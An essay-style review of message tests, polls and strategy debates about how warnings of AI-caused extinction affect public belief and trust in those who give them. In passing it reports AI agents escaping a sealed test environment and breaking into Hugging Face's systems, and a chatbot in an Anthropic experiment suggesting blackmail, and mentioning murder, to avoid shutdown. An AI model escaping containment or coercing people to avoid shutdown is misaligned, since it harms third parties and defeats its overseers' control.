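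The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz rejects both explanations in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. He says AI companies discourage their staff from talking about extinction, mainly through social pressure and sometimes by withholding permission, so most of those who speak publicly have already left. He mentions Robert O'Callahan, who resigned from Google because his team's new chips would speed up AI that he thought was already advancing too fast. This is fairly good evidence that the warnings of people like O'Callahan are not a marketing campaign. It is weaker evidence about chief executives, who could keep employees quiet to control the message.

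Sincere and self-interested people can also support the same policy. The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays had two groups of supporters, Baptists who thought drinking was wrong and bootleggers who profited when the shops were shut. In 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen applied the comparison to AI, casting believers in extinction as the Baptists and chief executives who seek regulation as the bootleggers. Yandle's example also shows the limits of arguing from motive, because whether the bootleggers profited has no bearing on whether drinking is harmful.

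### Whether the label lowers trust

None of the trust experiments described so far told a randomly chosen group of readers that a speaker was an "alarmist" or a "doomer" and then measured their trust in him. Rabinovich and colleagues came closest when they found that people trusted climate scientists less after reading that the scientists' job was to persuade. But a description of a profession's purpose is milder than a hostile name for one person, and it came from the researchers, whom readers had no reason to suspect. Someone who hears Sacks call Amodei a fear-monger may trust either man less.

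A hostile label can also have no effect on belief. The psychologist Michael Wood tested the phrase "conspiracy theory" in *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy* (2016). In his first experiment, 150 people rated a list of claims just as likely when he called them conspiracy theories as when he called them ideas. In the second, 802 people read an invented news story about political corruption and believed the allegations equally whether or not they were called a conspiracy theory. Wood did not ask about trust in the people making the allegations, and "alarmist" describes a person more directly than "conspiracy theory" does.

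Researchers could test whether a critic gains anything by rebutting a warning instead of only calling the speaker a doomer. They could show four groups the same warning about AI. One group would see no comment, and the others would each see a different one: a comment that only calls the speaker a doomer, one that alleges a financial motive, or one that names the overstated claim and gives a better estimate. The researchers would then measure trust in the speaker, trust in the critic and belief in the danger, and compare the group that saw only the label with the group that saw the rebuttal.

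## Message tests on AI extinction risk

Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have tested on the public warnings that AI could cause human extinction, so the response no longer has to be inferred from studies of smoking or climate warnings. Several of the testers want people to take the danger seriously, and some have tested their own messages. Most asked whether people believed the warning or found it compelling, but hardly any asked what people thought of the person who gave it.

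### Belief in the danger

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the largest experiments and reported them in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The three preregistered experiments took place in 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Participants were randomly assigned to read five news headlines with opening lines, or none. The headlines described AI as a threat to humanity, as a cause of present harms such as bias and misinformation, or as a benefit. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the style constant.

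The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 7% of the scale's range. By comparison, the best message in the 63-country climate experiment raised belief by 2.3 points out of 100, though the questions differed, and people who have thought little about a danger have more room to change their minds. When Hoes and Gilardi used a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31 and was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of hypotheses they had tested. There was no sign that extinction headlines backfired by making people doubt the danger.

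An older and much smaller set of tests had similar results. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to make the public aware of threats to human survival, surveyed 350 Americans before and after they read or watched one of seven items about AI, with 50 people per item. Average concern rose after every item, and so did the average estimate of how likely AI was to cause human extinction.

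Two of the items were articles in *Time*. Yudkowsky wrote that everyone on Earth would die if somebody built a superhuman AI under anything like present conditions, and his readers' average estimate rose by 11 points. Otto Barten, the Observatory's director, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy wrote the milder article, and its readers' average rose by about 4 points. The more apocalyptic article seems to have persuaded people more, but the articles differed in many ways besides severity, and with 50 readers each, some of the gap may be chance. All seven tests also lacked a control group, and people who answer the same question twice can guess what the researchers hope to see.

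A recent survey at Harvard has the same weakness. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at an evening event in March 2026. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. About 180 people came, and 89 completed the survey both before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent, if companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

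The 20-point rise in the median makes the change look larger than it was. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one. They chose between seven bands, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares counted each band as its midpoint, so the median rose 20 points by moving up one band. The mean rose only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

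Kestin and Soares ran the study themselves, one as speaker and the other as moderator, and they acknowledge that people may have felt some pressure to agree with a talk they had just heard. The audience was also far from typical. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Another forty people answered only the first survey. If the unconvinced were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the reported rise is too large.

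The people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about it raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten who called themselves experts raised theirs and two lowered them. The first group may have changed more because the arguments were new to them, but these groups are too small to support firm conclusions.

The way a survey collects people's estimates also affects them. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tested arguments for taking AI risk seriously on about 570 people. Their first estimates, and how far those estimates moved after they read the arguments, depended a good deal on whether they typed the estimate, moved a slider or pressed a button. These results come from a machine-written summary, PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion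 slightly*, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

When people also read counterarguments, more lowered their estimate of the risk than raised it. Without counterarguments, slightly more raised it than lowered it, and the average increase was 1.3%. The counterarguments matter because most people who hear an extinction warning in the news also hear somebody dispute it. The Harvard audience heard counterarguments too and still became more worried on average, perhaps because Soares was there to answer them.

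### Distraction from present harms

Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments mainly to test the claim that warnings of extinction distract people from the harm AI is already doing. Seymour and others have since repeated this claim. People in every group, including those who read about extinction, thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

The results are less clear than the title of their article suggests. In the second experiment, extinction headlines lowered people's ratings of how serious present harms would be by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, which was borderline significant after correction. In the third and largest experiment, ratings rose by 0.11, which could easily have been chance. The experiments therefore showed no consistent distraction, a slightly weaker finding than no distraction at all. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes says only that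 discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

The experiments concern individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as if it were human, notes that they leave open how extinction narratives affect research funding, regulators' attention and institutions' agendas. A minister with time for one AI bill has to choose between two subjects even if voters care equally about both.

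Even if headlines about extinction don't distract anyone from worrying about jobs, a listener who thinks an AI executive talks about extinction to avoid talking about jobs will trust him less. Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes, including feelings towards AI and willingness to sign a petition, but not trust in the people who give the warnings.

### Jobs and children ahead of extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports the most discouraging result for people who warn of extinction. In October 2025, the study tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The study used maximum difference scaling, in which each person saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, with actions such as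 signing a petition or contacting a representative in mind. Each person did this 15 times, so each message appeared about 3,500 times.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, those about children also did well, and those about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly. People more often picked the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk came last. In the demographic breakdown by Trippenbach and colleagues, it ranked last or second to last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although they write in their abstract that it came last in every group.

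Forced choices have an advantage over ratings. Asked to rate 18 messages from one to ten, many people would give high marks to most of them, and the researchers would learn little about which to use. But ranking messages against each other can't show how well any of them works, because one would come first even if all 18 were useless. Suppose that out of every hundred people, two would write to their representative without seeing any message, ten would write after a message about extinction and twelve after one about jobs. The extinction message would rank below the jobs message, even though five times as many people would write after seeing it as would write without any message.

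For the same reason, the ranking is not evidence of backfire, which would require a comparison group that saw no message. It is not evidence of a credibility cost either, because the survey did not ask about trust in the speaker. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that a popular movement focused on catastrophic risks would probably be "difficult, or even counterproductive", but their test gives some support only to the claim that it would be difficult.

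Three messages are also a small sample of what people can say about a theme. One of the mental health messages, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that it lowered the average for the whole theme. Without it, the mental health average was zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as best and worst about equally often. A different set of extinction messages might have done better or worse than these three.

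People were also predicting their own behaviour, and some of their comments in focus groups cast doubt on those predictions. They cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. People can rate a warning as the most compelling without going on to write a letter.

The team comes from the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They want governments to prevent an AI catastrophe, and they argue that public pressure over jobs and children could lead to rules that also help prevent one. They therefore had no obvious reason to want extinction messages to fail, although the result suits the strategy they recommend.

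The extinction message came last in October 2025, but this does not mean that people were indifferent to extinction, then or later. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI, but argue that this concern is shallow because people rank AI well below problems such as war and unemployment. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in late September, 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports a poll for the news organisation Politico in the United States, Canada and four European countries. More than half of adults in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and about half wanted a pause in its development. People can express concern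 in a poll without giving anything up, so these results do not refute the claim that the concern is shallow. But these two polls followed a summer of alarming news about AI, and a ranking made before that news may be out of date.

### Thoughts of death

Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological reasons why extinction messages performed poorly. People underestimate compounding growth, so rapid progress in AI sounds unrealistic to them. They engage less with information that they can't relate to their own lives. They also shut out reminders of death, an idea the team takes from terror management theory and applies to slogans such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies".

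The last of these reasons is the weakest. In the pooled fear-appeal experiments, mentioning death seemed at most to weaken a message somewhat at first. The team's own results also fit the idea poorly. Focus group participants discussing children and AI repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after long involvement with chatbots, and messages about children were among the most effective. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply after news of such deaths, and that searches for "AI regulation" rose with them in August 2025.

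A defender of the theory could reply that it concerns one's own death, and that a parent who reads about a teenager's suicide is not thinking of her own. But weapons of mass destruction would kill the reader too, and messages about them did better than messages about extinction. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is also hard for the theory to explain. Trippenbach and colleagues count it among the films that changed public opinion, and attribute its success to millions of viewers' memories of the bombing of cities in the Second World War. That makes sense if people respond to dangers they can picture happening to them, but it does not explain why viewers failed to shut out the thought of death.

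The simplest interpretation is that people find extinction by AI hard to imagine or believe. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of the psychological explanations applies to AI.

### Objections to the 2023 statement

People's own explanations support this reading. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement signed by hundreds of researchers and executives. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. In one survey, 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed. The researchers then asked a new sample of people whether they agreed and why, and sorted the explanations of the roughly 330 who disagreed.

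The most common objection, given by 36% of them, was that other problems mattered more. Another 23% did not believe that AI would cause extinction, and 22% said that it was not a threat yet. About 9% said that humans would keep AI under control, 9% mentioned its benefits, 5% thought it could not do such harm, and 3% called the idea science fiction. Some people gave more than one reason.

The most common objection was probably due to the statement's wording. The statement compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war, so a reader who thinks AI is dangerous but less dangerous than nuclear war has to disagree with it. Some of those who ruled out extinction said AI was concerning in other ways. Younger people were more likely than older people to say that other problems came first (43% against 28%), and many of them mentioned climate change.

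Distrust of the signatories is not among the recurring reasons people gave for disagreeing. This is mildly encouraging for them, since it suggests that most people who rejected the claim did so without accusing anyone of lying. But the question asked about the statement, not who was making it, and people do not always know or admit why they disagree, so someone who suspects an executive's motives may write that climate change is more urgent.

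On the Bayesian account, trust in a speaker falls most among listeners who find the danger far-fetched. Nearly a quarter of the objectors said outright that AI would not cause extinction, and these are the listeners a speaker should worry about.

### Executives' warnings and a real incident

In the summer of 2026 the research firm Engagious tried two ways of making the danger from AI seem less far-fetched. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes its focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial as they listened to show which passages they liked. Both rounds used a script arguing for AI regulation, which was meant to begin with present concerns, such as jobs and harm to children, and use the credibility gained there to introduce catastrophic risks.

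The first round took place on 28 and 29 July. The script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, to make catastrophe plausible. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of a recent incident. During an OpenAI test of their hacking skills in July 2026, AI agents escaped a supposedly sealed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

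Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that people no longer saw catastrophic risks as implausible fearmongering. This is the closest any AI message test has come to recording a change in perceived alarmism.

The account may have worked where the warnings had failed because outside investigators had confirmed the break-in, so listeners could believe it without trusting anyone in the industry. The break-in is also a much smaller event than extinction, so it is easier to accept.

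The evidence for the effect is thin, however. Engagious doesn't report its sample size, scores or client. Focus groups are usually small, and if each had about ten people, some forty people took part in each round. Engagious also made other changes to the script. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had done poorly, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which did better. In the new script, the speaker admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction and Hollywood, and participants responded by mentioning *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. That admission alone could have made the speaker seem more reasonable. Two more weeks of news about the attack may also have helped.

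In the first round, participants supported six specific policies, such as government tests of AI systems and a switch to turn them off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A speaker who wants those policies may not need to convince people that AI could cause extinction. Engagious also tested an opposing script that promised great advances in health, food and prosperity, and participants did not believe many of its claims. Overstating either the dangers or the benefits of AI can apparently lose an audience, though Engagious was testing a script in favour of regulation, and the client may have put less effort into the opposing one.

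### Trust in the people who give the warnings

None of these tests seems to have compared trust in a speaker between people who received different warnings, or measured that trust both before and after a warning. The table shows who ran each test and how close it came to doing either.

| Test | Participants | Who ran it | Nearest thing to a measure of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 Americans and Britons | Academic political scientists | None |
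| Existential Risk Observatory | 350 Americans | A group that warns about extinction risks | Trust in the news outlet |
| AI Impacts | About 570 people | A research group on the future of AI | None reported |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at a talk | The moderator and the speaker | Confidence in one's own estimate |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans | Groups that want AI regulated | None |
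| Survey on the 2023 statement | Roughly 330 people who disagreed | Researchers advising on how to communicate AI risk | Reasons given for disagreeing |
| Engagious | Not stated | A research firm, client not stated | Remarks about fearmongering |

The Observatory's results on news outlets suggest that trust affects how people receive a warning. More than 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and *Time*, against 55% and 62% for the two Fox News items. About half of the people who saw items from the more trusted outlets became more aware of AI as a possible cause of extinction, against about 30% for Fox. With 50 people per item, those shares amount to 24 to 26 people and about 15 people. The Observatory did not report whether a warning in turn changed anyone's trust in the outlet, and it did not ask about the authors.

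*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four texts. These were a summary of fears about AI by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher; a piece by Bill Joy on the dangers of technology in general; a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner; and a *Wired* article about AI misuse that did not discuss extinction. Researchers could adapt this design to test credibility by asking readers afterwards how much they trusted the writer. The test would be rough, because the texts differ in author, age and subject as well as in severity.

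On 9 September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that people widely saw Hubinger's post supporting Coxon as either a communications blunder or deliberate "fear marketing" by Anthropic, weeks before the company was due to sell shares to the public. A poll taken days later comes closest to asking the public whether it trusts the people who warn about AI. From 13 to 15 September, the London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico. According to Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, about half thought AI executives sincerely believed their warnings that AI could destroy humanity, while 26% thought the warnings were a marketing strategy to make the products seem more powerful or important.

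The most damaging suspicion about the executives, that their warnings are insincere, is common but was a minority view even among people polled at the height of the argument. Sincerity is only part of credibility, though, because a person can believe that an executive is honestly afraid of his product and still think badly of him for building it. In the Seismic Foundation's June 2025 survey of five countries, 42% of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did.

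The warnings have not yet divided Americans by party as news about the climate has. The figures in Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) imply that 61% of 2024 Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 72% of Harris voters, a gap of 11 points. The gap between Republicans and Democrats on whether the news exaggerates global warming was 72 points in 2025. The questions are different, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that a speaker can still reach both parties.

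Politico's poll also shows that people can believe in the danger without trusting the executives. About 63% of the sample saw at least a moderate risk, but only about half thought the executives were sincere. At least one respondent in eight must have taken the risk seriously without saying that the executives believed their own warnings. The poll was taken only once, so it can't show whether the warnings had raised or lowered anyone's trust.

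## What the evidence means for people who warn of AI extinction

People who believe AI could cause human extinction disagree about how to tell the public. Some would begin with the harm AI is already doing, and others would state the extinction claim immediately and bluntly. Some critics would rather nobody made the claim. All of them argue mainly about what will move governments, and none has measured how their approach affects trust in the speaker. Part of the evidence therefore has to come from experiments on other warnings.

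### Present harms first

Trippenbach and colleagues, in whose message test extinction ranked last, would start with threats to jobs, dignity, mental health and relationships. They expect public pressure over a specific harm to make politicians act, and the resulting laws to cover more than that harm. After the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots, for instance, a government might require safety tests before release and independent audits, impose legal liability and protect whistleblowers. These measures could also help prevent a catastrophe. They cite environmental policy as a precedent, because separate campaigns on air quality, wildlife and energy security grew into a single agenda.

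A recent trial supports the first step. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a technology founder's essay on the forum LessWrong, describes how the Social Change Lab, a British research group, had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58 and extinction came last with 14. The index ranks the harms but does not measure how many people a warning of extinction would move to act.

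The founder also contrasts a London protest by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. The protest drew about 300 people in February 2026, while the petition collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The numbers are not comparable, because signing is much easier than marching. But the petitioners had far more reason to think that a signature would help, because their own officials could grant what they were asking for.

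The second step relies on the analogy with the environment, which Trippenbach and colleagues call a heuristic, not a prediction. They admit that campaigns could achieve only age limits for chatbots, which would do nothing to prevent catastrophe, or could provoke the industry into dismissing the whole subject as a moral panic.

On the Bayesian account, a speaker who talks about jobs should lose little trust, because he says nothing that most listeners find far-fetched. But to warn of extinction he still has to move on from jobs, so he may only postpone the loss. Engagious wrote its script to make that transition, and conservatives did not go along with it until the second round, when the script included the Hugging Face break-in.

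Unlike a blunt speaker, he also risks having listeners decide that his concern about jobs is a pretext, and his opponents can quote the reasoning that Trippenbach and colleagues published.

### The case for bluntness

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Soares and Yudkowsky's organisation, wants the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI rejected advice to preserve its credibility by avoiding anything that sounds strange. It gave three reasons: other organisations already offer a weaker version of the message, audiences notice when someone is manipulating them, and only the full claim would justify a shutdown. The last is the strongest, because a politician who thinks of AI as an ordinary industry with some unpleasant side effects will not agree to close it down.

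MIRI expects to lose some credibility. It accepts that people may discount what it says or stop inviting it at first, but trusts that its reputation for straightforwardness will survive. In *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, a member of its staff distinguishes credibility from respectability: "Respectability may be overrated, but credibility is not". Almost none of the experiments followed listeners for longer than a day, so they can't confirm that a blunt speaker loses only respectability.

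Soares went further in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He argues that listeners notice when a speaker is embarrassed by a belief and come to see it as shameful too. His main evidence is the advance praise for his book with Yudkowsky. Of seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. However, most of the famous people they emailed without an introduction did not reply, most elected officials declined to comment, and those members of Congress who praised the book in private would not do so publicly. The praise shows that some serious people will engage with the claim after reading a whole book about it, but it is weak evidence of how people react to the claim in a headline.

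ControlAI, a British non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, has firmer numbers. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, describes meetings she and her colleagues held with British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. One in three agreed to support a public statement that acknowledged the risk of extinction and called for regulating the most powerful AI systems, although people had told ControlAI at the outset that no lawmaker would accept such wording. More than 110 had supported it by the time of ControlAI's *2025 Impact report*.

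These figures refute the prediction that no politician would sign, but they do not show that bluntness works better than a milder approach, because ControlAI did not offer some lawmakers a milder statement for comparison. Lawmakers who agree to a 45-minute briefing on AI risk are probably more open to the subject than other lawmakers, and a signature commits them to little.

García Martínez's method is also less blunt than the 2023 statement. She thinks she lacks the standing to assert an extinction risk herself, so she shows lawmakers the statement and its signatories, including the eminent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Lawmakers then have to judge the signatories' credibility instead of hers. This should work best with people who respect scientists and executives, and Engagious's conservatives did not seem to.

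Soares says that "courage" refers to the content of a message, and he grants that seeming arrogant or overconfident can cause a backlash, which fits Ma's finding of a small loss of trust with forceful vaccine messages. Most people who warn of extinction think it is possible or fairly likely rather than certain, and they can say so as plainly as Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone would die.

### The case for dropping the claim

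Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2025 that people should regard AI as a normal technology, like electricity. They expect AI to take decades to change the economy, leaving time to adapt, and they consider a catastrophic loss of control a speculative danger. They also think that policies meant to prevent it, such as limiting who may build powerful models, would concentrate power and make society less resilient.

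Anyone who accepts this evidence should not warn of extinction. But someone who believes in the danger cannot follow that advice without hiding what they think. To persuade them, a critic would need to show that even sincere warnings do harm.

In the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, says that the money flowing to the rival camps has polarised the field, so that policymakers either embrace AI safety or push back against it while the effects of AI on civil rights need attention. Her objection is plausible, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on individual readers can't refute it.

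### The date in *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 with the forecaster Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and others. In it, AI companies build a superhuman programmer in March 2027 and use it to speed up their own research. In one of the scenario's two endings, AI kills almost everyone by 2030.

*AI 2027* was named after the most likely single year in its forecast, but the median was later. A person can think 2027 likelier than any other year and still think a later date is more likely than not. Few people who saw the title would have known this. When Kokotajlo wrote in November 2025 that he now said "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty, some newspapers reported that he had postponed the end of humanity.

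In early 2026 the AI 2027 team graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. Progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and most of the other predictions were on schedule. The scenario predicted a superhuman programmer 23 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, that would take roughly 35 months, which moves it to early 2028. A one-year delay is a modest error for such a forecast, but anyone who judges it only by the year in its title will find it wrong. A few months later the team moved its median forecasts earlier again, by roughly a year and a half.

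Kokotajlo and Lifland published many small predictions that anyone could check before their main one came due, a practice Rode and Fischbeck recommended to climate scientists. This distinguishes Kokotajlo and Lifland's revisions from Prince Charles's habit of setting a new deadline when the old one passed, though a hostile listener will compare the two. The grading and the earlier medians also make it harder to accuse the pair of moving dates only in the convenient direction. But they graded their own predictions, and no study has tested whether forecasters lose less trust if their forecasts are openly graded.

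The date also had a benefit, because people read scenarios that are set out month by month. According to Soares, Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027* shortly before an interviewer asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he didn't know. But Trippenbach and colleagues point out that a burst of media attention does not automatically lead the public to act.

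MIRI avoids giving dates, which exposes it to a different complaint. In the LessWrong discussion of *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, one commenter objected to Yudkowsky's view that endpoints are easier to predict than the steps towards them, because it looked like a way to make the forecast impossible to refute. Another replied that scientists can predict the climate of 2100 without knowing the weather in two months. Endpoints are sometimes easier to predict, but people trust climate projections partly because earlier ones turned out fairly accurate, and nobody has such a record for superintelligence. Refusing to give a date protects a speaker from missing a deadline, but it also gives sceptics no reason to change their minds.

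### What "10%" commits a speaker to

If Hubinger's estimated risk of over 10% in a decade were spread evenly, it would be a little over 1% a year, so he would be about 99% confident of surviving the next twelve months. A speaker who explains this when giving the warning can better defend it if the year passes without catastrophe.

Someone who warns of extinction while working at an AI lab also has to explain why he is helping to build the technology. Axios notes that a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty, but almost nobody would accept those odds from a plane or a drug. It compares the warning to Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Passengers would want to know why Boeing was building it. Listeners who hear no good answer may conclude that the speaker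 does not mean the number, which would damage his reputation for integrity as well as accuracy.

The well-known estimates also refer to different outcomes. Hinton has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%. Amodei's 25% is the chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes other than extinction. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, avoided giving an overall figure. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without better ways of aligning it with human aims, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. A decade without disaster would not disprove a conditional warning like his if nobody had built superintelligence in that time, and the condition also makes clear what to prevent.

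Expert surveys have not produced an agreed estimate of the risk. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Kestin and Soares used for comparison, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. A campaigner who quotes the mean and a sceptic who quotes the median are both reporting the survey correctly. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, of the Forecasting Research Institute, says that researchers do not know how to elicit reliable forecasts of unlikely events. In his institute's 2022 tournament, experts on various dangers put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, while superforecasters, people with an excellent record on ordinary forecasting questions, put it at 1%.

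Narayanan and Kapoor would leave such numbers out of policy because there are no past extinctions by AI to count and no tested theory to calculate from. If a speaker gives one anyway, Howe's sea-level experiment suggests that people would probably trust a range with both ends stated more than a single figure. A range of "1% to 20%" is also closer than "10%" to what the experts as a group believe, though it sounds vaguer.

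### Company leaders and paid campaigners

If parliamentarians suspect that the companies' chief executives are exaggerating to attract investment, García Martínez considers that a fair concern. She replies that Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some employees were willing to forfeit millions of dollars in shares. This evidence makes the warning more credible, but it gives no reason to trust the executives.

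People who warn of AI extinction could make themselves more believable by asking for something that would hurt them, which a self-interested speaker would be unlikely to do. Kokotajlo told The Philadelphia Inquirer that safety advocates are not raising the alarm to help AI companies. But he sees a real risk that many of them are too close to the companies and too reluctant to propose solutions that would hurt the companies much. If he is right, even campaigners who own no shares in them may look compromised.

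Campaigners also have to explain their funding. The Future of Life Institute, which funds work against extreme risks, planned to spend $100,000 a month on AI safety content, and ControlAI has paid YouTube creators. Hank Green, a popular science presenter who made one of these videos, told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. He probably protected his own credibility by admitting this, but he weakened the message.

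But creators can get more views by making more alarming claims. Drew Spartz made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down, and few people watched it. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from the same research paper, and the video got 10 million views. Creators can see the extra views within days, but they can't see any trust they lose by frightening people.

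### Remedies people can believe in

Almost everyone who warns of extinction now proposes a remedy. In July 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-authors called for a "verified slowdown" and a deal between the major powers, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Companies would disclose everything except the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders could check their work. ControlAI asks members of Congress for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. As a first step, MIRI wants governments and companies to prepare an "off-switch", meaning the international controls they would need to halt dangerous projects quickly.

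In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely American voters, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. But people can want an off switch without believing that anyone could build it or would use it, and response efficacy depends on that belief.

Some of Engagious's liberal participants thought companies would flout the rules or the government would enforce them badly, and one woman asked who was regulating the regulators. Some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if the United States restrained itself, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. García Martínez heard more general despair from parliamentarians who asked how anyone could manage AI when governments had not even managed to remove videos of suicides from the internet. She answers that this is the reason to act before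 the technology is released.

The verification terms in these proposals address such doubts by explaining how each side would know that the others were complying. A campaigner who asks for a treaty without mentioning inspection leaves out what his audience most needs to hear. The evidence for this advice is indirect, because the pooled fear-appeal experiments mostly concerned steps people could take themselves.

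A lawmaker can table a question or vote on a bill herself, so she is more like the people in those experiments than a voter is. This may partly explain why ControlAI does well in private meetings with a claim that does badly in tests on the public.

### Concealment and emphasis

Soares's most serious objection to softened warnings is that they are dishonest and that people notice. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 and that Soares describes as more or less a requirement for annual safety reports. He had urged its drafters to say more explicitly that AI threatens extinction. Politicians instead talked about AI regulation as a burden on innovation or a favour to established companies. In the MIRI essay, Soares says their reaction makes sense, because people who really expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual reports, and listeners who notice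 the mismatch will look for another motive.

A friend who helped to draft the bill drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares concedes that the episode fits both views. Later events don't favour his view either, since a frank essay by Clark provoked Sacks's charge of regulatory capture.

No experiment has measured how much trust an AI campaigner loses when he is found to have hidden his real view. The nearest evidence is Attari's finding that people trust a climate scientist much less when his own carbon footprint is large, which is also a mismatch between words and actions. It is reasonable to expect that being found out would reduce trust more than frightening content did in Ma's experiment.

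People who understate a danger can also lose trust if it arrives, as did the experts who reassured residents of L'Aquila before the 2009 earthquake. No one would be alive after an extinction to blame those who had played down the risk, but smaller disasters may well come first, and people will remember who called the worry overblown.

Hiding a view also harms people other than the speaker. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger treat the difficulty of talking about extinction as a risk in its own right, because a society can't assess a danger it can't discuss. They compare this to the reticence of climate scientists. Soares describes a dinner where guests who shared his fears told an elected official only that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he worried about superintelligence wiping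 everyone out, possibly starting within three years.

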